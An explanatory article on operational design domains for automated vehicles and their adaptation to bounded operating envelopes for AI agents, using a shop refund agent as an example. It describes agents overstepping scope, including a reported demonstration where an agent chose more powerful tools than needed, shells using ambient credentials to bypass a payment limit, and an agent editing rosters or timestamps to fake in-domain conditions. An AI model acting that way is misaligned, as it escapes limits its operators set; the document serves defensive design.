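# Operational design domains and bounded operating envelopes for AI agents

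## What an operational design domain is in automated driving

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which an automated system may run without a human in charge. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road type, weather, speed and traffic. A carmaker states an ODD to tell buyers and regulators where a system works. Test engineers derive their tests from it, and the car's software needs it to detect when to hand over control. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, are now adapting the idea, with tasks, tools, data and accounts in place of roads and weather. Nearly all the vocabulary comes from a few standards for cars and one unusually detailed UN regulation.

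### The definition and the kinds of condition

Most documents in the field repeat the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard engineers know as J3016. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions include, but are explicitly not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

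ODDs can be very narrow. Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary entry, gives two examples. One is a driverless vehicle that may operate only inside a defined area, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The other is a feature for slow motorway traffic in fair weather, where the lane markings are good and there are no roadworks.

Three documents turn the definition into something that an engineer can fill in. PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI, is a taxonomy, a tree of attributes from which to choose. ISO 34503, whose title begins *Road Vehicles*, builds on such a taxonomy and adds requirements for the format of the finished description. OpenODD, a project of the automotive standards association ASAM, aims at a version that a computer can read and check. The attributes fall into three broad groups:

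- **Scenery:** the type of road, its lanes and junctions, the geographic area.
- **Environment:** weather, light and similar conditions.
- **Dynamic elements:** the kinds of traffic around the vehicle, and the vehicle's own speed.

In a small example from ASAM, the ODD consists of a divided single-lane road with a T-junction, and passenger cars as the other traffic. The ODD does not include what those cars do, such as braking or pulling out. Specifying that behaviour produces a scenario, which is the unit that engineers test.

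No such tree of attributes can be complete, since the world will always contain something its makers left out. ASAM therefore asks for a weaker kind of completeness, in which the description must place every attribute in the tree either inside or outside the ODD, with no fuzzy zone between. The boundary has to be sharp because a car on the road must determine from its own measurements whether it is still inside the ODD.

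### Designed for, expected and current conditions

The ODD describes the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in. ASAM calls the real world around the vehicle the operational domain, and the two usually differ. People in the field often use "ODD" for the place where a vehicle is driving, which ASAM lists as a misuse.

The operational domain can be split once more into the conditions a vehicle will meet over its time in service (the target operational domain) and the conditions it is in now (the current operational domain). If engineers design a shuttle for dry roads in daylight, and a town buys it for a route that runs until seven in the evening all year, the target domain includes dark December evenings but the ODD does not. Anyone can find that mismatch before the first trip by comparing the two descriptions. A sudden downpour can put the current domain outside the ODD even when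 the timetable fits the design, and only the vehicle's sensors can detect that change.

That second event is an **ODD exit**, the moment when actual conditions stop satisfying the ODD. It can happen even if the vehicle has not moved. The **fallback** is what the system, or a person taking over, does next. The term also covers the response to a failure inside the ODD, such as a dead sensor. If the trip cannot continue, the fallback aims for a **minimal risk condition**, which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped state to which a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. "Minimal" is relative to the circumstances. Stopping in a live motorway lane is hardly safe, but it may be the best option left. BSI notes that the form of the condition depends heavily on the ODD.

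Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by attaining a minimum risk condition. If the evidence for safety within those conditions is too weak, the developer may have to restrict them further, so the limits of an ODD depend partly on what the developer has been able to demonstrate.

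### Why a level means little without its domain

The best-known part of J3016 is its scale of six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the system. At Levels 1 and 2, a human drives with support. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task, but a person has to remain ready to take over. At Level 4, the system also handles the fallback. The levels do not specify where, when or how fast a vehicle can drive.

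ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the technically equivalent international edition of J3016, assigns levels to features rather than to vehicles. One car may carry several features, each with its own level and its own ODD. Its examples include a Level 3 feature for dense traffic on controlled-access motorways and a Level 4 feature for a geographically fenced city centre. The Level 4 feature needs less from humans but would be no use to a commuter who lives outside the fence, so the levels alone don't show which feature is more capable.

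Level and domain are thus separate design choices, and a developer can change one without the other. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 originally capped automated lane keeping at 60 km/h, and a later version raised the cap to 130 km/h. This greatly expanded the domain without changing the driver's role. A developer could instead keep the same motorways and speeds but remove the need for a driver. The exception is Level 5, where the ODD is unlimited by definition.

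### One complete cycle: automated lane keeping

Automated lane keeping steers, accelerates and brakes a car within its lane on motorway-type roads. It was one of the first commercially available systems for passenger cars to take over the driving task, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a page from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the requirements for approval and specifies, with figures, what must happen from when a car enters its ODD until it leaves.

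**Entry.** The system is off whenever the driver starts the car. It may become active only after a deliberate action by the driver, and only if all of these conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over.
- No failure affects the system's safe operation or its functions.
- The data recorder for automated driving works.
- The environment and the infrastructure allow operation.
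- The system's self-check has succeeded.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists, and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

Only two of the seven conditions concern the world outside the car. The other five concern the machine and the human who serves as its fallback, so the system requires an attentive driver just as it requires a motorway.

While active, the system continuously checks for failures and monitors how far its sensors can detect objects. It also monitors the driver, and must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt. To treat the driver as available, the system must have at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or an input to the controls, each confirmed within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it immediately warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it requests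 a takeover.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The system must generally issue one immediately when any of the entry conditions fails. For events that nobody could know of in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, it must issue the demand when it detects them. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts.

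The request starts with a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and any film or game on the car's own screens stops. Within 4 seconds the warning must escalate, with a vibration or similar physical cue if the car is moving. The system keeps driving throughout. It may slow down but should not normally stop, because a driver just looking up from a screen needs a car that is still under control. Control passes to the driver once they hold the steering wheel and the system confirms that they are attentive, for instance by checking where they are looking. The driver can also end the automation by overriding the system with the steering wheel, or with the pedals while keeping a hand on the wheel.

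If the driver does not respond to the request to take over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. This may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, in which case it may start immediately. The hazard lights come on, and the car slows to a standstill with a target deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s². It stops on the hard shoulder or another suitable place if it can change lanes and conditions permit, and otherwise in its own lane. The system then switches itself off. The car will not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

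At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds, and braking to a stop at 4.0 m/s² takes about 160 more. If the car holds its speed during the request, the request must come more than half a kilometre before the exit. At 60 km/h about 200 metres would be enough. Sensor range and the quality of the fallback therefore limit how wide the domain can be. The regulation requires the manufacturer to declare a maximum speed based on how far ahead the sensors detect, and allows that speed to exceed 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre.

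In an emergency manoeuvre, the system brakes as hard as necessary or swerves when a collision is imminent, then continues to operate. The system has to handle hazards inside the ODD, whereas an ODD exit requires it to stop driving.

These figures come from the version in force since January 2023, which has since had four supplements. According to the summaries in *UN R157* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the supplements cover data recording, cross-references, electromagnetic interference, lane changes and the wording about engine starts. The summaries don't mention the takeover timings.

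### The general regulation of 2026

Regulation No. 157 covers one feature on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. The forum voted on identical texts under two international agreements, and GlobalAutoRegs now lists the texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The secretary of the responsible working party expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date roughly a month after the vote, but the January estimate is probably more reliable because it comes from a named official.

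The new rules rely less on fixed time limits and more on evidence. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, monitor it in service and record safety-relevant data. The vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" where older documents use "minimal risk condition". According to draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the final state must be. The vehicle should stop fully with the parking brake on, but it might do so in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or at the nearest parking spot.

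In autumn 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper to the working group with open questions about how to define the condition, whether a feature should switch off after reaching it, and what the system should record after an ODD exit.

### The vocabulary of AI agents

An **AI agent** is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A **tool call** is a request in the model's output to an outside program, such as a shell command, a database query or a payment. The **harness** is the software around the model that gives it instructions, runs its tool calls and manages its memory.

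The **system prompt** is the standing set of instructions a developer or operator places before the user's request. It usually describes the agent's job and its limits. The **context window** is the amount of text the model can consider at once, including the system prompt, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. On a long task, the text may outgrow the window, and the harness must then drop or condense some of it. A **sandbox** is an isolated computing environment where the agent's commands run. They cannot reach files, accounts or networks outside it unless someone has given them access.

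An AI agent needs an ODD, but an ODD alone is not enough. A car has only a few possible actions, which are steering, accelerating, braking and signalling. Even so, Regulation No. 157 includes limits on actions among its conditions. For example, it allows an ordinary lane change only when there is a reason for one. An agent with shell access can take far more actions, and the same tool that lists the files in a folder can delete them. An agent's **operating envelope** is therefore its ODD together with limits on what it may do within that domain, such as which actions it may take, how much it may spend and how long it may run.

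An agent can leave its envelope either because its operating conditions no longer hold or because it takes an action it isn't permitted to take. Suppose an operator permits an agent to read from a test database. If a wrong setting connects the agent to the live database, it is outside its ODD, even if it only reads. If it deletes a table in the test database, it is still within its ODD but has broken a limit on action.

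## Translating the dimensions to software agents

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's refund policy applies, and then either pays through a payment tool or passes the case to an employee. The shop permits it to run only under these conditions:

- The customer is in the European Union.
- The order data are less than an hour old.
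- Staff are on duty.

Together, these conditions make up the agent's ODD. Its operating envelope adds two limits on action: 100 euros for any one refund and 2,000 euros for all refunds in a day. If a customer in Lyon asks for a 140-euro refund, the agent is inside its ODD but may not pay, because the amount exceeds the limit for one refund. If a customer in Zurich asks for 20 euros, the amount is within that limit but the agent is outside its ODD, because Switzerland is not in the EU.

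### Pairing driving conditions with agent conditions

*Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) merged the main taxonomies for road vehicles into a single tree. Its main branches are road infrastructure, operating constraints (such as speed limits), objects, connectivity, weather and zones. Most of these have a plausible counterpart in software.

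| Driving condition | Counterpart for an agent | In the refund agent's envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Road type and area | The task, the tools and accounts within reach, the legal territory | Refunds for customers in the EU |
| Weather and light | How complete, correct and recent the data are | Order data less than an hour old |
| Speed | The size and rate of actions, and the number of steps between checks | 100 euros per refund, 2,000 euros per day |
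| Other road users | Customers, employees and other programs that act on the same records | No condition, although an employee may be editing the same order |
| Connectivity | Network access, valid credentials, working outside services | Only an indirect condition, through the age of the data |
| A driver who can take over | A person who can take over | Staff on duty |

Weather corresponds to data quality because both affect what the system can perceive. Fog hides a stopped truck from a car's cameras. Similarly, if a customer cancels an order at 13:40, an agent working from a 13:00 copy of the database will still see the order as open.

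Speed in driving corresponds to the size and rate of an agent's actions, because both determine how much damage can occur before anyone reacts. Under the shop's limits, the agent can pay at most 20 wrong refunds of 100 euros before the daily cap stops it. Software also has a dimension that driving taxonomies lack, whether someone can undo an action. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts the ODD to agents that defend computer networks, sorts deployments on this basis. Some agents only give advice, while others contain an attack with measures they can roll back within a set time. The strictest obligations apply to agents that take steps with legal or business consequences, such as revoking credentials.

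### Published adaptations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already applies the definition of an ODD to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). Choosing the dimensions is harder. Al-Shareefy and colleagues tried to generalise the driving taxonomy to all intelligent systems, but their result covers land and air vehicles, and only one of its seven classes is for signals and data streams.

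Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, moved furthest from the road. Observing that nobody had extended ODDs beyond automotive attributes, Khlaaf proposed five categories for AI systems in general:

- **Application domain:** the field of use, such as health, law or finance, with a separate risk assessment for each.
- **Users:** everyone with a part in the system, including the people whose data it processes. This category has nine roles for a human in the loop, among them correcting errors and bearing accountability.
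- **Vector:** the part of the system through which a hazard or an attack can arise, such as the training data, the model or the interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, religion and other traits on which a system might discriminate.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power.

For the refund agent, this list raises questions that the road conditions do not. An analyst who considers language together with the chat interface would ask whether the agent refuses more refunds to customers who write poor German. But several of the categories cannot serve as conditions for when the agent may run. A customer's age does not take the agent outside its domain, and neither does the fact that it could lose money. Khlaaf designed the taxonomy as a basis for people to assess risk, and to address the difficulty of assessing general-purpose models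 for every possible task.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, wanted a domain that software can check while the agent runs. They define an ODD as a certified subset of all the world states that the agent could reach, so that the current state is either in the set or not. Five dimensions describe a state:

- **Physical:** geometry, obstacles and movement.
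- **Perceptual:** which sensors work and how well they can see.
- **Contextual:** time of day, occupancy and access restrictions.
- **Governance:** who has authorised what, and in which zones.
- **Social or normative:** restricted roles and privacy constraints.

The first three dimensions come from the driving standards, and the last two are additions. One example is a care-home robot that uses a language model as its planner. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. The robot could physically enter, but the visit would be outside its operational design domain (ODD), so the system blocks that part of the plan. The dim corridor to Room 12 remains inside the ODD as long as the robot keeps to a speed limit.

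Bensalem and colleagues add an "autonomy envelope" that sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and the longest it can run before a checkpoint. Software derives all three from the current state and tightens them as conditions worsen. If three of the shop's four employees went home sick, for example, the refund agent could remain in its ODD but need approval for every payment.

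*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's environment, much as J3016 separates automation level from operational design domain. A fixed level is easier to explain and certify, while a variable one better suits a shop whose staffing changes by the hour. A developer can combine the two approaches by fixing a maximum level and letting the software only lower it.

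The most detailed adaptation for a single industry is a working draft for banks. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a bank make a testable claim about each agent, with four parts:

- an autonomy tier, from T0 (no ability to act) to T4 (no approval at the time of action);
- an ODD, consisting of the use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure;
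- the permitted and prohibited actions, chosen from 12 classes that run from reading data to creating other agents, ordered mainly by how hard it is to reverse them;
- a control envelope, meaning the safeguards around the agent.

They list 52 candidate use cases as domains, including mortgage origination, trade surveillance and disputed payment handling. In this scheme, the refund agent would be at tier T3 because it handles whole cases and asks a person for help when it cannot continue. Its ODD would be refunds for EU customers. Its permitted actions would include reading records and moving funds, and its prohibited actions would include changing access rights. The two euro caps would belong to the control envelope.

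The claim applies to one deployment with a particular model version, harness, tools and credentials. Hsu and colleagues point out that a product with read-only access in a sandbox carries a different risk from the same product with live credentials. A vendor's certificate for the product is therefore not enough to establish whether the shop's agent is reliable.

These proposals disagree most about what belongs inside the ODD. Khlaaf includes the people and assets that could be harmed. Bensalem and colleagues include institutional permission, so a room can be physically accessible and still outside the domain. Hsu and colleagues separate actions and safeguards from the domain. *AI-GRACE* (2026) combines nearly everything in one "Agent Operating Envelope", which covers accounts, data, tools, counterparties, limits, duration and the conditions for revoking permission. The World Economic Forum's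 *AI Agents in Action* (2026) likewise proposes a single authorisation profile for each deployment.

Separate headings make it easier to see what a change affects. If the shop raises the refund cap to 150 euros, its customers and data requirements stay the same, but the old test results are less useful because a wrong refund now costs more. Hsu and colleagues therefore derive their tests from all four parts together.

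### Intent, environment and execution

Bensalem and colleagues draw a further conclusion from their model. They argue that no single check can secure an agent, because the facts it needs become available at different times. They divide the work among three layers:

- **The user layer** examines the plan before the agent observes the world. It compares the plan with the user's intent, the rules and ethical constraints. In the care home, it rejects a plan that omits the water or enters a room during rest hours.
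- **The operational layer** works after the sensors report and before the robot acts. It determines whether the world is inside the ODD and sets the autonomy envelope.
- **The functional layer** works during the action. It limits speed and force, and halts the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

The proof compares pairs of runs. In the first pair, the plan is the same on two days, but Room 15 is open on one day and closed on the other. A check based only on the plan must return the same answer on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. In the second pair, the plan and starting conditions are the same, but one run may end in a collision and the other not, depending on how the robot and the residents move afterwards. A check before the start cannot distinguish these runs. A developer could postpone every check until the robot is moving, but by then an unauthorised plan might have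 done something irreversible. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a safe design needs at least three separately certified stages.

This argument is convincing about when to check, but it establishes less about how many components are needed. A single program that performs all three checks in sequence counts as three layers with hidden boundaries in the proof, so the argument rules out checking only once but doesn't rule out building a single checker. The objection to hidden boundaries is practical, because an outside auditor could not measure how reliable each stage is.

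The boundary between intent and environment is also less clear for the refund agent than for the robot. If the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, nobody can tell whether a payment complies until the agent has read the order. The agent plans its next step after each tool result, so the sequence of checks has to restart at every consequential tool call. The architecture allows for some of this, because the plan can go back to the user layer for revision when problems arise in the lower layers.

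Suppose now that each layer does its job in 99% of runs. A run is safe only if all three succeed. Each layer fails in 1% of runs, and in the worst case the failures never coincide, so together they spoil 3%. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ as the success rates of the three layers, the general bound is:

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 = 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

If the failures are independent, the result is 0.99³, or about 0.9703. If all three layers always fail on the same runs, it is 0.99. The whole system is at best as reliable as one layer, because each layer guards against a different danger and cannot back up the others. If the refund agent had three such layers and handled 500 requests a day, at the 97% floor at least one layer would fail on an average of 15 requests a day.

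Calculating the floor requires only the three layers' separate success rates. For an exact figure, Bensalem and colleagues multiply the user layer's success rate by the operational layer's rate on plans that passed the user layer and the functional layer's rate on runs that passed both. The result can be much higher than the floor if the early checks remove the plans that would cause problems later. For the care robot, they assume separate success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a floor of 0.77. They assume that the last two rates are 0.94 and 0.96 after filtering, which gives a product of 0.857.

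Another of their formulas is wrong as stated. It starts with the floor and adds, for each pair of layers, the probability that both fail together. By a standard inequality in probability theory, the result is a ceiling, but they present it as a tighter floor. With their own inputs, the supposed floor is 0.830, which is above the exact value of 0.826. A developer who relied on this formula could overstate a system's safety.

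Even the correct formulas require success rates that are hard to obtain, because each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, several layers may share one language model and its mistakes, and the rates must be measured again after a model update. Bensalem and colleagues describe the formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates that anyone could issue today.

### Whether a digital agent needs the third layer

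The functional layer exists because a robot moves continuously, and a collision depends on what happens after the movement starts. A refund has no trajectory to steer between the decision and the effect. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) treats every function call as a read or a write on an underlying database. On that view, the software around an agent can hold each write, check the intent and the current data, and then execute or reject it. Many writes are also reversible, which weakens the premise that correction always comes too late, although a payment to an outside account may be hard to recover.

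Real systems are more complicated than this model. Suppose two copies of the refund agent are running, and the day's refunds stand at 1,950 euros. Both copies check the total at the same moment before paying 40 euros each. Either payment alone would bring the total to 1,990 euros, so both pass the check, and the shop ends the day at 2,030 euros. *AI-GRACE* therefore requires deployment decisions to cover concurrent actions, their sequence and their aggregate exposure. The shop can solve this particular problem without continuous control by reserving the money and recording the new total in one indivisible operation.

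Outside systems are more difficult. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, warns against treating a tool call's successful return as proof that a task is complete. For example, a payment service may accept a refund that the customer's bank rejects two days later. An agent that wrongly assumes the money arrived would misinform the customer, and one that wrongly assumes it did not might pay twice. Park recommends verifying the actual change, such as through a status callback or a confirmation email.

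The objection therefore succeeds against the proof as written, since much of the proof's support for the third layer comes from physical motion. However, some facts about a digital action exist only during or after execution. For the refund agent, checking the results would serve most of the functional layer's purpose. An agent that runs a shell command for six hours would need something closer to the original layer, because a person or program may have to interrupt the command.

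### Where the pairing fails

A car can measure rain, light and distance, but no instrument measures whether a message is an ordinary refund request. Suppose a customer writes that a glass jug arrived cracked, asks for 30 euros back, and mentions that her son cut his hand on it. The customer is in the EU, the data are fresh, staff are on duty and the amount is below the cap, but the message is also a possible injury claim, which the shop would want a person to read. Only a reader who understands the text can notice this, and in an automated system that reader is likely to be a language model with weaknesses similar to the agent's.

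Conditions of this kind are common outside engineering. For AI systems that govern companies, *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) counts laws, and how humans and other AI systems interpret them, as a significant part of the operating context. Bensalem and colleagues' governance and social dimensions raise the same difficulty. Their operational layer always returns the same verdict for the same estimate of the world, which makes it easy to audit. But if the estimate is "routine refund" when the message is an injury claim, the layer will make the same mistake every time.

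For some tasks, an agent cannot tell whether it is operating within its domain until it has done much of the work, whereas a car can detect snow without first driving through it. Hsu and colleagues give a worked example of an agent that reviews alerts about suspicious bank transactions. Its domain includes structuring, in which a customer splits a large sum to avoid reporting thresholds, but excludes money laundering through trade. Someone has to investigate an alert to determine which of these it involves, and that investigation is the agent's job.

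Operators can replace a condition that needs interpretation with one that can be measured. The shop might define "in the EU" by the delivery address on the order. A program can check the address reliably, but this changes the condition slightly, so a customer in Lyon who sends a gift to Zurich falls outside it. "Staff on duty" has a similar weakness, because a name on the roster does not show that anyone is paying attention. UN Regulation No. 157 addresses this by requiring recent signs that the driver is alert. For bank employees who approve an agent's actions, Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long they take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch planted errors.

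The list of domains is also open-ended. Road taxonomies are long, but new kinds of road or weather seldom appear. Hsu and colleagues expect their preliminary list of 52 use cases to grow. Each use case also varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of failure and the jurisdiction. Even with only three values for each of these four factors, 52 use cases become 4,212 combinations. They conclude that an industry can standardise the format of an agent's ODD, but each institution has to write the contents for its own agents.

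Users add to the variety. In Park's example, an employee asks an agent to "prepare for a business trip", which could involve flights, visas, expenses or a slide deck. A developer cannot list every such task in advance, so the envelope needs a rule for unlisted tasks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) excludes unspecified consequential actions from the permitted set. This is safe, but it can make an agent useless for work that its operator forgot to mention.

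Finally, an agent can change the environment that its ODD describes. A car doesn't change the road or the weather, but every write by an agent alters the data it will act on next. If the refund agent refunds 60 euros and then consults a copy of the order from 20 minutes earlier, the copy meets the one-hour condition but is already wrong because it doesn't include that refund. An agent with wider access could also change whether its conditions appear to hold, by editing the staff roster or the time stamp on the data.

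Hsu and colleagues place changing permissions and creating other agents at the far end of their scale of actions, because both extend what an agent can do. *AI-GRACE* does not allow an agent to expand its own privileges at any level of independence. For the shop, this means the agent can read the roster, the clock and the daily refund counter but cannot write to them. Operators need to take similar care with changes made by people. Hsu and colleagues warn that a bounded deployment can become unbounded without anyone deciding that it should, when a vendor updates the model or an administrator adds a tool or broadens a credential.

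## Limiting where a general-purpose model acts, not what it can do

The sensors, software and tests for a motorway lane-keeping system all assume lane markings and a barrier between the carriageways, so on a farm track the system would work badly as well as being unauthorised. By contrast, the developer of the language model in the shop's refund agent trained it on nearly every kind of text, and the shop then put it to work on refunds. The shop's operating envelope doesn't remove the model's ability to write Python, translate Portuguese or draft a contract.

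An operator can bound such an agent by limiting its **ability** or its **reach**. Limiting ability means changing the model itself so that it does a kind of task badly wherever anyone runs it. The refund agent's envelope limits only reach, which means it restricts the data, tools, credentials and networks available in one deployment without changing the model.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) sorts deployments by what the system can perceive and affect. Its scale has five levels, from a model that only reasons over text someone gives it to one that makes changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The same model is at the third level with read-only access to a database and at the fourth or fifth with write access. Operators can raise the level by accident, because an agent receives a tool's privileges along with the tool (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating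 Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*).

### Assessing a model without a domain

Khlaaf argues that evaluating the risk of a general model is intractable without a defined operating envelope. A risk combines the severity of a hazard with its likelihood, and both depend on the setting. A model that sometimes misreads dates might cost the shop 30 euros, but the same fault in a hospital's medication schedule could injure someone. A general model has so many possible uses that the list of risks has no natural end. An assessor can't shorten the list by studying the model's design, because the design determines how the model learns, not what it learns.

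Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation, where an authority approves a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements. No standard procedure certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. By the same logic, AI assessors should not have to work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task before assessing it for one.

This is a good argument about where to start, but the comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Aircraft designers choose wings and engines with certification requirements in mind, whereas the shop selects a finished model that nobody designed to handle refunds. The shop's assessment therefore leaves most of the model's abilities unexamined. Also, only a complete assessment is intractable. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon before anyone has chosen a deployment.

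### The objection from surplus ability

A sceptic can reply that a declared domain reveals little about a model that can do far more than its deployment needs. A car's ODD is informative partly because the car drives worse outside it. A language model may still be competent when it goes beyond refunds into database administration, so the declaration describes only what the shop intends the model to do.

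*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports a small demonstration in which an agent running on GPT-5.1 had five tools, including a shell, which runs any command typed into it. The task required only reading and writing files, and no attacker was involved. In 4 of 10 runs, the agent went beyond the task's scope, typically by choosing a more powerful tool than it needed.

Organisations already employ people who can do more than their jobs require. A refund clerk, for example, may also know how to forge an invoice. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* attributes organisations' tolerance of this to other controls, such as supervision, professional obligations and the prospect of losing one's job. Software can reproduce some of these controls, for instance by implementing separation of duties as an independent approval step. But an agent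 has no career to lose, so a job description is a weaker safeguard for an agent than for a clerk.

An agent needs access as well as skill to do damage, so limiting where it acts can limit the harm it does. For example, an agent that can write code to delete a database still can't delete one it cannot connect to. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that agent failures depend both on whether something induces the model to act and on which resources the action can reach. It identifies nine "capability surfaces", including files, credentials, cloud infrastructure, code repositories and physical actuators.

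Withholding tools limits an agent's actions more effectively than its messages. Even without other tools, the refund agent can still message customers, and it could promise money the shop does not owe or reveal another customer's address.

### The gap between executable and authorised actions

Two sets make the disagreement more precise. Let *E* be the set of **executable actions**, meaning everything the agent could carry out with its tools, credentials and network connections. Let *A* be the set of **authorised actions**, which the operator has permitted. The gap is the part of *E* that lies outside *A*:

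gap = *E* \ *A*

Each member of these sets is a complete action, such as "refund 60 euros on order 4417 to the card that paid for it", rather than a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the big cloud providers' permission systems mostly work at the level of tools. They can check whether an agent may call a payment service, but not whether a particular call is authorised for the current task and user.

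Suppose the shop's payment tool accepts any whole number of euros from 1 to 1,000. For one order, *E* then contains 1,000 possible refunds. The shop's limit authorises at most 100 of them, which leaves at least 900 in the gap. If a developer builds the 100-euro limit into the tool, *E* shrinks to 100 refunds, though the model is as capable as before. If the customer paid only 40 euros, refunds of 41 to 100 euros are still executable but unauthorised, so part of the gap remains. The number of actions is only a rough guide to danger, since deleting one database can do more harm than 900 wrong refunds.

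The opposite mismatch occurs if the shop authorises the agent to resend lost parcels but gives it no tool for doing so. That action then belongs to *A* but not to *E*, and the task usually fails.

The gap can grow without any change to the agent. When the last employee goes home, the refund agent leaves its ODD and *A* becomes empty, but *E* stays the same, so every executable refund is now in the gap. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* describes a similar case in finance, where a firm has evaluated a trading agent under assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can invalidate the evidence from that evaluation and so end the agent's authority to trade alone, even though its model, tools and credentials haven't changed.

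### How one general tool widens the gap

Suppose a developer wants the refund agent to check delivery dates in a courier's log files. Searching a file takes one shell command, so the developer adds a shell. The list of permitted tools grows by a single line, but the set of executable actions grows much more:

1. A shell can run any program the agent's account may use, including ones that alter the logs if the account has write access.
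2. The agent can write new programs and run those too, so the list of installed programs is no limit.
3. Commands inherit the credentials in their environment, which Goel calls "ambient authority". If the developer stored the payment provider's key there for the payment tool, the shell can read it.
4. With network access, a command can use that key to request a 900-euro refund directly from the provider. The 100-euro limit sits in the payment tool, which this request bypasses.
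5. A command may start other systems that have wider privileges. Goel describes a sandboxed agent that triggers a software deployment pipeline, which then runs with production credentials.

A list of permitted tools therefore does not specify which effects an agent can have. Removing other tools does little to limit those effects while the shell remains. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, inventoried one coding agent's session and found that 5 of 10 classes of effect remained reachable through the shell after every tool named for them was removed.

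A browser causes a similar problem. A single tool that opens pages and clicks can issue refunds, change prices and edit the staff roster if the browser is logged in to the shop's administrator account. *E* also grows whenever the web team adds a button to the administrator's page, even if nobody changes the agent or its tool list.

One remedy is to describe tools by their effects. *ToolFence* (2026) gives each tool a label such as "read", "financial" or "delete", and marks the parameters that matter for authority, which for a payment function might be the recipient and the amount. The labels are informative for a function with one effect, but nearly all of them could fit an unrestricted shell, so labeling it would rule out very little.

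### Narrow functions and what they cost

A narrow refund function could accept only an order number and an amount. Its code would send the money to the original payment card and reject amounts above 100 euros. Safin and Balta call such restrictions on a tool's targets and inputs "tool fencing". The restrictions hold whatever the model outputs, because the tool's code enforces them. The agent could still refund the wrong order or issue a refund based on a false story about a broken jug, but it could not send 900 euros to a stranger.

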